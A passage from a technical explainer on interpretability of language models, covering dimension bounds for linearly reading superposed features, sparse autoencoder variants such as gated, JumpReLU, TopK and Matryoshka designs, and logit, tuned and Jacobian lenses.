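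d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ)

Let μ = ε/k. At most k active features add error to any one reading, each by less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε whichever features are active.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because the proof must also rule out unusual arrangements in which feature directions nearly coincide but the readouts still work. Garg and colleagues put the inner products bᵢ·aⱼ between readouts and feature directions into an m-by-m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, its other entries are interference, and its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed d. Noga Alon proved that if an n-by-n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than η, its rank is at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)). So if d is too small, some interference must be large.

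A single disturbance of slightly more than ε/k does little harm, so one large entry is not a contradiction. The proof needs a single readout that many features disturb, so Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. They conclude that if d is below the bound, each group contains a pair with interference above ε/k. In a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between any two that interfere this strongly, every group of that size then contains a line. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in such a graph, which here is at least 2km. For a million features with 20 active, the groups have about 12,300 members and the graph has at least 40 million lines.

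Each line represents a large entry in at least one of the m rows, so at least 2k features interfere with some readout. At least k of them shift it in the same direction. An input with only k of these features active, all at full strength, shifts the readout by more than ε even though the feature it is meant to detect is absent. So d cannot be below the bound.

### Why a bias and an activation function barely help

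Garg and colleagues show that the bound also holds for an easier task, in which features are either present or absent and each reading only has to be above a threshold when its feature is present and below it otherwise. This task is relevant to real networks because their neurons add a bias to the inner product and apply an activation function.

A bias shifts all of a neuron's readings by the same amount, and an increasing activation function preserves their order. If k other features can make the reading higher when a feature is absent than when it is present alone, neither operation can separate the two cases. Any readout that succeeds with a bias and an activation function would also succeed as an inner product with a threshold, which the theorem already covers.

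This result concerns how d must grow if the readout must never fail. It doesn't contradict the toy experiments, where the ReLU was decisive, because those models were trained to minimise average error and the combinations of features that cause errors were rare.

### Typical inputs

A readout that works for every input must work even for the worst set of 20 features out of a million, where the interference lines up. Vompa sets a weaker requirement. He fixes the set of active features first and then draws all the feature directions at random from the unit vectors, so the interference among the active features has no special tendency to line up. Each feature's direction again serves as its own readout.

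The disturbances now have random signs and partly cancel, so their total grows like √k instead of k. Vompa shows that the interference in any one reading reaches ε with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over all m features gives at most 2m·exp(−dε²/2k). Without noise, every reading is therefore within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The table shows the dimensions required for m = 1,000,000 features when different numbers of them, k, are active. It assumes a failure probability of 0.01 and an allowed error of 0.5, just small enough to distinguish a feature with value 1 from an absent one. The last column gives k ln(m/k), the number of dimensions non-linear recovery needs, up to a constant factor.

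| Active features (k) | Linear readout, typical input | Linear readout, every pairwise overlap below ε/k | k ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 760 | 6,400 | 61 |
| 20 | 3,100 | 103,000 | 216 |
| 100 | 15,300 | 2,580,000 | 921 |

For k = 20, the guarantee for every input requires about 34 times as many dimensions as the guarantee for a typical input. A factor of 20 comes from replacing k with k², and the remaining factor of 1.7 comes from having to control every pair of features instead of every single reading. For k = 100, the random construction is useless because it needs at least a million dimensions, which is enough to give each feature its own.

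This construction is guaranteed to work with 103,000 dimensions, but a better arrangement might need fewer. We can't calculate how many fewer from the lower bound, because it contains an unspecified constant. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the typical-input guarantee with 20 active features, but 103,000 exceeds the width of even large models. Nobody knows m or k for a real model, so the table is only a guide to scale. The number of active features matters far more than the size of the dictionary. Going from a million features to a billion, with k still at 20, raises the typical-input figure only from about 3,100 to 4,200.

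The weaker guarantee rarely fails, but its failures can be severe. In 3,060 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.02. But among a million features, the 20 that overlap most with a given feature have inner products of around 0.08 with it. If those 20 are active together while the given feature is absent, its reading is about 1.6, well above the 1 it would have if it alone were present.

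Vompa's formula is also somewhat cautious. A more precise Gaussian estimate of the failure rate never exceeds the formula's bound, and it closely matched the observed rate when failures were rare in his simulations, which used up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives sharp cutoffs for the number of dimensions needed when features are yes-or-no and have random directions, so that even slightly fewer dimensions are not enough. To detect which of a million features are present when 20 are active, its formula gives about 2,200 dimensions with a detection threshold halfway between 0 and 1, and about 1,200 with a threshold of 0.68. The higher threshold helps because absent features vastly outnumber present ones, which makes false alarms the greater risk. These values are exact only in the limit of large k and m, but they show that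 a well-chosen bias can reduce the required dimension by a constant factor for typical inputs.

Li and colleagues focus mainly on computation, such as detecting whether both features of a pair are present. By their formulas, doing this for every pair of the same million features takes between about 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions, depending partly on the bias and partly on how we count failures. All the pairs containing a given feature share its interference, so one unlucky input can cause many errors at once. The average number of errors can therefore be high even when almost every input produces none, and keeping that average near zero takes more dimensions. These figures cover only the width of the activation being read. Each pair also needs its own neuron, so a million features need about 500 billion neurons.

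### When features are correlated

The typical-input results assume that directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. Vompa acknowledges that nothing guarantees this in a language model and calls the connection to real models speculative. Training could easily break the assumption, because it sets the directions using text in which some features often appear together.

Elhage and colleagues added correlated features to their toy model. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. With still less room, the network merged each pair into a single direction for their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, where their interference did no harm. On this account, interference is undesirable, and correlation only affects which features interfere with each other.

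Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can also be useful. For example, if two words always appear together, both can be given the direction 1/√2 in a one-dimensional space. Each word then contributes 1/2 to its own reading and, through interference, 1/2 to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent.

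More generally, if the values of all m features vary only within a d-dimensional subspace, a linear readout can recover every feature exactly after projection onto that subspace, however many are active. This does not violate the k² bound, because that bound applies only when the readout must work for every combination of k features, and here most combinations never occur. Word counts in real text come close to this condition, since a modest number of patterns accounts for much of their variation.

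To see whether networks use such patterns, Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU network of the toy experiments on real text. They split Wikipedia articles into passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. The words served as features, so the researchers knew the true features and the correlations between them were realistic. When they compressed the words into 200 dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors shared directions because filtering out interference requires a direction of roughly full length for every feature, while projecting onto a subspace can work with much shorter ones.

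In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the feature directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and the direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it tends to appear with. When "December" was present, it raised the reading for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months summed to nearly zero. No month's direction was perpendicular to the others, yet a linear readout explained 98 percent of the variance in the month features.

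The network explained more than half of the variance in "Beatles" and the band members' surnames across passages it had not seen in training, but almost none of it when each word was the only one in the input. In 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles", interference from the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", they produced a false signal, which the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed. At a looser standard of half the variance explained, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words from one 800-dimensional network, while another 4,073 words needed a non-linear readout.

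This is good evidence that bounds based on random directions can overestimate or underestimate how many dimensions real data needs. Correlated features can fit in far fewer dimensions than independent ones when they appear in their usual combinations. But related directions also undo the cancellation that Vompa's bound relies on. If 20 active features each have an inner product of 0.1 with a related feature that is absent, they raise its measured value to 2, and only a bias suited to that context can remove the false signal. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a complete mathematical account of when a network uses interference and when it filters it out, and their network reconstructs lists of words instead of predicting text.

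A reading that uses context is partly a guess based on what usually occurs together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a model that recognizes Christmas partly by its association with December has to recognize it without that cue.

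## How is a dictionary of features learned from activations?

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model in advance, so researchers must learn the dictionary and the sparse codes together from activations alone. Most use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that is usually much wider than its input. Each hidden unit, or latent, is a candidate feature.

### The training procedure

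The recipe that later designs modify comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They ran a small transformer on 40 million passages of text and saved its activations at 250 tokens in each. They then shuffled these 10 billion vectors, so that each training batch mixed many texts. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations (8,192 in their case) and subtract a vector c from each. This bias captures what the activations have in common. It starts at the geometric median of a sample, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled activations.
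2. For each latent i, take the inner product of h − c with the latent's readout direction bᵢ and add a constant βᵢ.
3. Apply a ReLU to get the coefficient zᵢ.
4. Multiply each feature direction aᵢ by its coefficient, add up the products, and add c back. The sum ĥ is the reconstruction.
5. Compute the loss, which penalises both reconstruction error and large coefficients.
6. Adjust c and every aᵢ, bᵢ and βᵢ slightly to reduce the average loss over the batch.

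Steps 2 and 3 are the encoder and step 4 is the decoder. In symbols:

zᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ·(h − c) + βᵢ)

ĥ = c + z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ

Loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

Bricken and colleagues took a million such steps and used no activation twice. They found that more training data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

The last term of the loss is an L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, weighted by λ. L1 is used instead of L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, because gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly. L0 measures sparsity more directly, but it changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

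The L1 penalty can be reduced without making the code any sparser. If the encoder halves every coefficient and the decoder doubles the length of every feature direction, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls by half. Repeating this would make the penalty arbitrarily small. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by resetting every feature direction to length one after each step. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, left the lengths free and penalised each coefficient multiplied by the length of its direction, a product that the rescaling does not change.

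### The linearity claims in each part

The design of an SAE builds in most of the linearity claims distinguished earlier.

| Part of the SAE | Claim it builds in |
|---|---|
| The decoder adds up its terms | Features' contributions to the activation add |
| Each latent has a single coefficient, which multiplies a fixed vector | A feature has one dimension, and its intensity is length |
| The encoder takes one inner product per latent | One fixed readout direction, followed by a threshold, can read the feature |
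| The weights are the same for every text | A direction keeps its meaning in every context |
| The loss penalises all of the error | The whole activation is a sparse sum of features |

Training fits the best SAE of this form whether or not the claims are true of the model. For example, if a feature occupies a circle, the SAE has to represent it with several one-dimensional latents. The loss does not depend on the model's output, so the design does not assume that adding a feature's direction changes the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues point out that the effects on the output can therefore serve as an independent check.

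The encoder's assumption is the most restrictive, because a one-step encoder may be unable to recover the code even when an activation is an exact sparse sum. One example is the Mercedes-Benz frame, whose three directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ sum to zero. A latent for feature 2 should output 1 for a₂ and 2 for 2a₂, so its bias must be 0. It should also output 1 for both 2a₁ + a₂ and a₂ + a₃, so its encoder weights must have a dot product of 0 with a₁ and with a₃. But a₂ equals −a₁ − a₃, so their dot product with a₂ would also be 0, when it should be 1. No encoder weights can meet all these conditions, although checking which wedge contains the activation always gives the right code.

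Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder partly because they worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has almost the same form as an MLP layer. This argument is reasonable for features that the next layer uses directly, but less convincing for those that the model extracts over several layers. Iterative methods such as matching pursuit can find codes that a one-step encoder misses, but they need more computation per activation.

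In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector for each feature in the encoder, which reads the feature, and the decoder, which writes it. They did this partly to avoid having to choose which of two vectors was the feature. Bricken and colleagues let the two vectors differ. Their SAE had three latents for different kinds of base64 text, which encodes data as letters and digits. The three decoder vectors were similar, but the encoder vectors were further apart, which reduced interference among the latents. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors.

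### Separating detection from measurement

The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small, a problem called shrinkage. Suppose an activation contains one feature with value 1, along a direction of length one. With c = 0, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the loss is smallest at z = 1/2, even though z = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. A lone feature with value v gets the coefficient v − λ/2, or 0 if v is below λ/2.

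Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for shrinkage in trained SAEs. They froze the decoder and the set of active latents, then searched for the coefficients that best reconstructed each activation. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these coefficients were larger on average than the ones the encoder produced. Using them closed only part of the gap to an SAE trained without the penalty, so rescaling the coefficients after training only partly fixes the problem.

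Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the problem to the encoder's two jobs, which are to detect whether a feature is present and to estimate its value. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their gated SAE therefore computes two readings for each latent:

gᵢ = bᵢ·(h − c) + βᵢ

rᵢ = sᵢ(bᵢ·(h − c)) + βᵢ′

The coefficient is ReLU(rᵢ) if gᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. Both gᵢ and rᵢ use the same direction, but each has its own scale and constant. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of gᵢ, so it no longer shrinks the estimated value.

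The on-off decision gives gradient descent no gradient to follow, so the loss includes an extra term to train it. This term measures how well the positive parts of the gᵢ alone would rebuild the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. It raises the computation per training step by half, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50 percent more latents to keep the comparison fair. The gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality, in models of up to seven billion parameters. Human raters who did not know which design a latent came from found latents from the two designs about equally interpretable.

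Because both readings use the same direction, a gated latent is equivalent to a single reading passed through a JumpReLU, a function that leaves the reading unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such thresholds directly, one per latent.

For example, suppose interference produces readings of up to 0.4 when a feature is absent, and the reading is 2 when it is present. An ordinary ReLU would have to add a constant of −0.4 to remove the false readings, which would also reduce the true reading to 1.6. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 removes the false readings and keeps the true reading at 2.

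The JumpReLU loss replaces the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents. Moving a threshold θ slightly almost never changes this loss for any one activation, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly because a few readings always lie near θ. Raising θ past a reading turns that latent off, which lowers the penalty by λ but usually worsens the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the net effect from the readings in a narrow window around θ and adjust θ accordingly.

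On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, SAEs with about 131,000 latents reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs with the same number of active latents, and at least as well as the TopK design described next. However, more latents were active on over a tenth of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary.

### Choosing the number of active latents directly

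With a penalty, researchers can set the sparsity only indirectly, by trying different values of λ. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a TopK SAE, an idea Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013. The encoder computes all the readings, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, so no penalty shrinks the coefficients. When they repeated their shrinkage test on TopK SAEs, the coefficients that best reconstructed the activations were no larger on average than the encoder's.

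The threshold in a TopK SAE changes from token to token so that exactly k latents are active each time. Its main fault is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, even though some tokens carry more information than others. Trained SAEs can also overfit to their k. Reconstruction got worse when researchers allowed many more active latents than in training. Adding a second loss term, computed with 4k active latents, largely fixed this but made reconstruction at k slightly less accurate.

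*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes only the average number of latents used per token, k. For a batch of n activations, the method keeps the nk largest readings in the whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. This makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid this after training, the method uses a single fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest surviving reading over many batches. The trained SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

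With an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK. The number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token. Many of the lowest counts were on the marker that opens each text, as expected, since it carries almost no information. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK always had a smaller reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but with 32 or 64 active latents its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more, so a smaller error can still affect more important parts of the activation.

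Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address a different fault. In a large dictionary, pressure for sparsity can replace a general feature with many specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and requires several nested groups to rebuild the activation, each without help from the latents outside it. With group sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, the loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors:

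Loss = |h − ĥ(m₁)|² + |h − ĥ(m₂)|² + … + |h − ĥ(m)|²

Here ĥ(mᵢ) uses only the first mᵢ latents, and any of the methods above can impose sparsity. The early latents have to be useful on their own, which favours general features, while later latents can add detail. The result depends on the group sizes, which the researcher chooses.

All these designs keep the linear decoder and read each latent with one inner product. They change how the SAE decides which latents are active, or which latents must work together, without relaxing the assumptions in the table.

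### Dead latents

Many latents in a large SAE become inactive during training. A latent that is zero for every activation has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and cannot recover. Researchers typically call a latent dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. In one test by Gao and colleagues, up to 90 percent of the latents died without preventive measures.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points during training, they looked for latents that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps. They reset each one to point toward an activation that the SAE reconstructed badly, choosing activations with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on them. They also made the new encoder vector short, so that the latent would start weakly active and have little effect on the others. The loss still spiked after each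 resampling, and resampling too often made training fail.

Gao and colleagues instead added a loss term, with a small weight, that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. At each step, the term uses the 512 dead latents with the largest readings. This increases computation by about 10 percent. They also initialized each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector. With both changes, only 7 percent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

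A low share of dead latents doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were active on perhaps one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable. In Nanda's replication, no latent was dead, but more than half belonged to such a cluster. The latents in this cluster had nearly identical encoder vectors, and on one input 95 percent of them were active at once. Nanda could not work out what their shared direction meant.

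### Reconstruction against sparsity

For a dictionary of a given size, using fewer active latents generally increases reconstruction error. Researchers therefore compare designs at equal sparsity, as in the results above, or plot error against the number of active latents.

Neither reconstruction error nor sparsity measures whether an SAE has found features. An SAE with as many active latents as the activation has dimensions can reconstruct the activation without finding any. In GPT-2 Small, where activations have 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues saw signs of this with 256 active latents and clear signs with 512, when many latents were active on a large share of tokens. At the other extreme, they note that an infinitely large dictionary with only one active latent per token could be perfect on both measures. It would have a separate direction for every possible activation, so we would learn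 nothing from it about how activations are built.

Between these extremes, they fitted a formula for the error of SAEs trained on GPT-4. It has one term that shrinks as the dictionary grows and another that does not:

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The error is expressed as a share of the activations' variance. With 32 active latents, the floor is about 20 percent, and the formula gives a total error of about 30 percent for a dictionary of 16 million latents. With 128 active latents, the floor is 18 percent and the total is 23 percent. By this fit, adding latents to the 16-million-latent dictionary without limit would remove only about a third of its error with 32 active latents. The fit must fail eventually, because an infinite dictionary with one active latent has no error, but it describes the dictionary sizes trained so far.

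The floor on reconstruction error bears on the claim that the whole activation is a sparse sum of features. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that no dictionary could compress. The difference matters because a model could be using the structure but not the noise. Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish the two.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

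An SAE reconstructs the activation at one place in the model. Several related designs keep its encoder and decoder but change what they reconstruct. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups these designs as methods for extracting features across several layers.

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. If x is the input, the loss is

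Loss = |MLP(x) − ŷ|² + sparsity penalty

where ŷ is the decoder's weighted sum. Its readout directions therefore belong to the layer's input space and its feature directions to the output space. The MLP's neurons already work this way, and the transcoder replaces them with a larger number of units, of which only a few are active at a time.

Transcoders make it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer. With an SAE on each side of an MLP, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one passes through all the layer's neurons and depends on the rest of the input. With transcoders, each unit adds its feature direction to the residual stream, and a later unit reads the stream with its own readout direction. The inner product of these two vectors gives the strength of the units' direct connection, apart from a rescaling that models apply before each MLP. Using a transcoder requires a stronger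 assumption than using an SAE, because the layer's computation, and not just its output, must be close to a sum of separate effects that each depend on a single direction in the input.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit reads from one layer's input and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several layers strengthen the same feature in turn, a single unit can represent the whole sequence. In 2025, Ameisen and co-workers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in language models.

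A crosscoder gives several layers a common code. Its encoder adds up readings from the activations of all the layers, and its decoder has a separate feature direction for each layer:

zᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ¹·h¹ + bᵢ²·h² + … + βᵢ)

ĥˡ = cˡ + z₁a₁ˡ + … + zₘaₘˡ for each layer l

The superscripts number the layers, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors across them. Crosscoders are useful because a feature written to the residual stream can stay there for many layers, and separate SAEs would learn it repeatedly. This design assumes that such a feature has the same value in every layer and that only its direction and length change.

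The h's can also come from two models that process the same text, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. If a latent has a long feature direction in one model and a near-zero one in the other, fine-tuning may have added or removed that feature. But an L1 penalty on the lengths can also shrink a short direction to zero when both models have the feature.

### From one-layer models to GPT-4

Four projects in 2023 and 2024 took SAEs from small research models to commercial ones.

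| Work | Model | Activations | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Mainly the residual stream | Twice the stream's width in the main comparison |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream at the middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
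| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |

Cunningham and colleagues scored how interpretable their directions were and also tested whether they could use them to pinpoint a behaviour. They gave the model sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and then replaced some coefficients with those from a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They needed to change fewer learned directions than principal components to move the model's predictions equally close to those for the "Vanessa" version.

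Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One neuron in their transformer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, but the dictionary had separate latents for patterns such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. The researchers warned that the computation required could prevent the method from scaling. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would have about 20 billion parameters.

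Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues reported results from a production model. They found features for people, places and security flaws in code, many of which responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images, although the SAE was trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but 65 percent of them were dead, which left only about 12 million usable. In the smallest dictionary, 2 percent were dead.

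Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions in place of the real activations, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent as much computation. A more common measure compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the performance. This figure is misleading because zeroing the residual stream destroys the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues also reported that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

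Both models are now several generations old. Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied the later SAE designs to open models and to new kinds of data. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses JumpReLU SAEs on MLP activations. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses a BatchTopK SAE with only 3,000 latents to look for kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another. The SAE's input combines a representation of the text with the probabilities the language models assign to it, so its latents describe differences in performance as well as properties of the text.

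*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that training a BatchTopK SAE amounts to assuming that the codes of different tokens are independent. This is false of text, since a passage about cats at one word is usually still about cats at the next. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the BatchTopK rule for individual tokens but also learns a separate timescale for each feature.

The number of decoder values to learn is also a concern. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reduces it by restricting each feature direction to a few coordinates of the residual stream, chosen at random before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, seven coordinates per direction retained 84 percent of the performance that an unrestricted decoder recovered, with 293 times fewer decoder values to learn. This result also casts doubt on the performance measure, which again uses zeroed activations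 as its baseline. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the model's own feature directions to lie along seven random coordinates. If a dictionary restricted in this way scores well, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

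## How can readout directions be derived from the model's own outputs?

The unembedding matrix W_U, which produces the final token scores, has one row per token. Each row is a readout direction that is labeled by its token and directly affects the output. SAE latents, by contrast, come without labels, and SAE training ignores how the model uses an activation. Using the unembedding directions at an earlier layer requires accounting for the layers in between. Methods that do this are called lenses.

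### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*, leaves out the remaining layers altogether:

scores = W_U norm(h)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final activation. A logit is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability, hence the name logit lens. The logit lens gives the scores the model would produce if no later layer added anything. These scores are meaningful only if directions represent the same things at this layer as at the end, which is roughly true of late layers but often false of early ones.

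*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lower layers rank generic tokens such as "been" and "not" highest. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens to correct for the changes between layers. The tuned lens multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector before unembedding it. Each layer has its own matrix and vector, trained to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens.

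A lens can predict the model's output well without showing accurately what an activation contains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on a question that requires a model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". From 38 percent of the way through the model, the tuned lens already ranked "red" first, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix barely changed the activation, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector, which is the same for every text.

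### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses the model's own derivatives instead of a trained predictor. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The final activation at the same position, or at any later position t′, then shifts by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. It has d rows and d columns, and each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final activation changes with one coordinate of the earlier activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can calculate the Jacobian.

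The Jacobian differs between texts and positions because attention patterns and active neurons differ. A single Jacobian therefore mixes a direction's general effect with the model's use of it in one sentence. To isolate the general effect, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h)

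The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of h with that token's row of W_U J_ℓ. This row, the token's J-lens vector, is its readout direction at layer ℓ.

The average includes later positions because a model may store a concept well before outputting it. For example, at the word "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball is relevant but unlikely to be the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, notes that J-lenses restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens.

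On the Gemma prompt about webs, "spiders" appears in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and is the top token from layers 22 to 24. Words for spider body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", follow at layer 25. Fitting the lens requires d backward passes per passage but no labels. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a J-lens fitted on just ten passages was better than both other lenses at finding such intermediate concepts.

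### One linear map for all the later layers

The J-lens assumes that an average first-order effect can approximate everything the later layers do. To see the consequences, suppose activations have two coordinates and a single neuron lies between layer ℓ and the output. The neuron applies a ReLU to the second coordinate and adds the result to the first. The score for "spider" is the first coordinate of the final activation.

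A small increase in the second coordinate raises the "spider" score by the same amount when the neuron is active and has no effect when it is inactive. If the neuron is active on 30 percent of tokens, the average effect is 0.3 times the increase, and the J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0.3).

| Activation | Actual "spider" score | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
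| (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

In the second row, the J-lens picks up a contribution that the logit lens misses, but underestimates it. In the third row, it gives a false negative score. The J-lens effectively treats a neuron that is either on or off as always 30 percent on. A real model has many such neurons, as well as attention patterns that change with the text.

The average also depends on which texts and distances it includes. In *J-space, open models*, Elie reports that in six open models, at most a quarter of a change's immediate effect reached even the next token, and that changing the text corpus changed the lens. These figures are provisional because an AI agent ran most of the experiments and wrote the article, and Elie does not claim expertise in the field.

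Under special conditions, the averaged Jacobian is the best possible linear readout. Stein's lemma states that if x has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then for any smooth function g

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average gradient, as in the J-lens, and the right side gives the coefficients of the least-squares linear prediction of g from x. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the J-lens to the optimal linear readout. It includes explicit terms for the deviations caused by non-Gaussian activations or non-linear later layers.

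Both kinds of deviation matter in a language model. A feature that is usually absent has a distribution far from Gaussian, and the output also depends on activations at other positions. The J-lens is useful partly because it differs from a regression. According to the invited review, a regression from activations about basketball to final activations would also capture whatever the model usually goes on to compute in such contexts. A Jacobian measures the effect of slightly strengthening "basketball" while all else stays the same, so it mostly excludes these later associations.

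### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors form an overcomplete set. According to Gurnee and colleagues, they typically span the whole residual stream. Since every activation is then some weighted sum of them, the researchers require sparse, non-negative coefficients and define the J-space as the set of vectors

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them non-zero

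where v₁ to vₙ are the J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, the set of all their non-negative combinations, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, because adding two of its members can produce a vector outside it. In the Mercedes-Benz frame, the J-space for k = 1 would consist of three half-lines from the origin. The sum of a₁ and a₂ is −a₃, which lies on none of them. For k = 2, the cones would be the three wedges between the directions, which fill the plane. In thousands of dimensions, cones with 25 edges leave almost all of the space uncovered, even though a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives nearly 10¹⁰⁰ such cones.

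The formal definition in an appendix differs slightly from this description. It writes the J-space as

F = the union of span{vᵢ : i in S} over all sets S of k tokens

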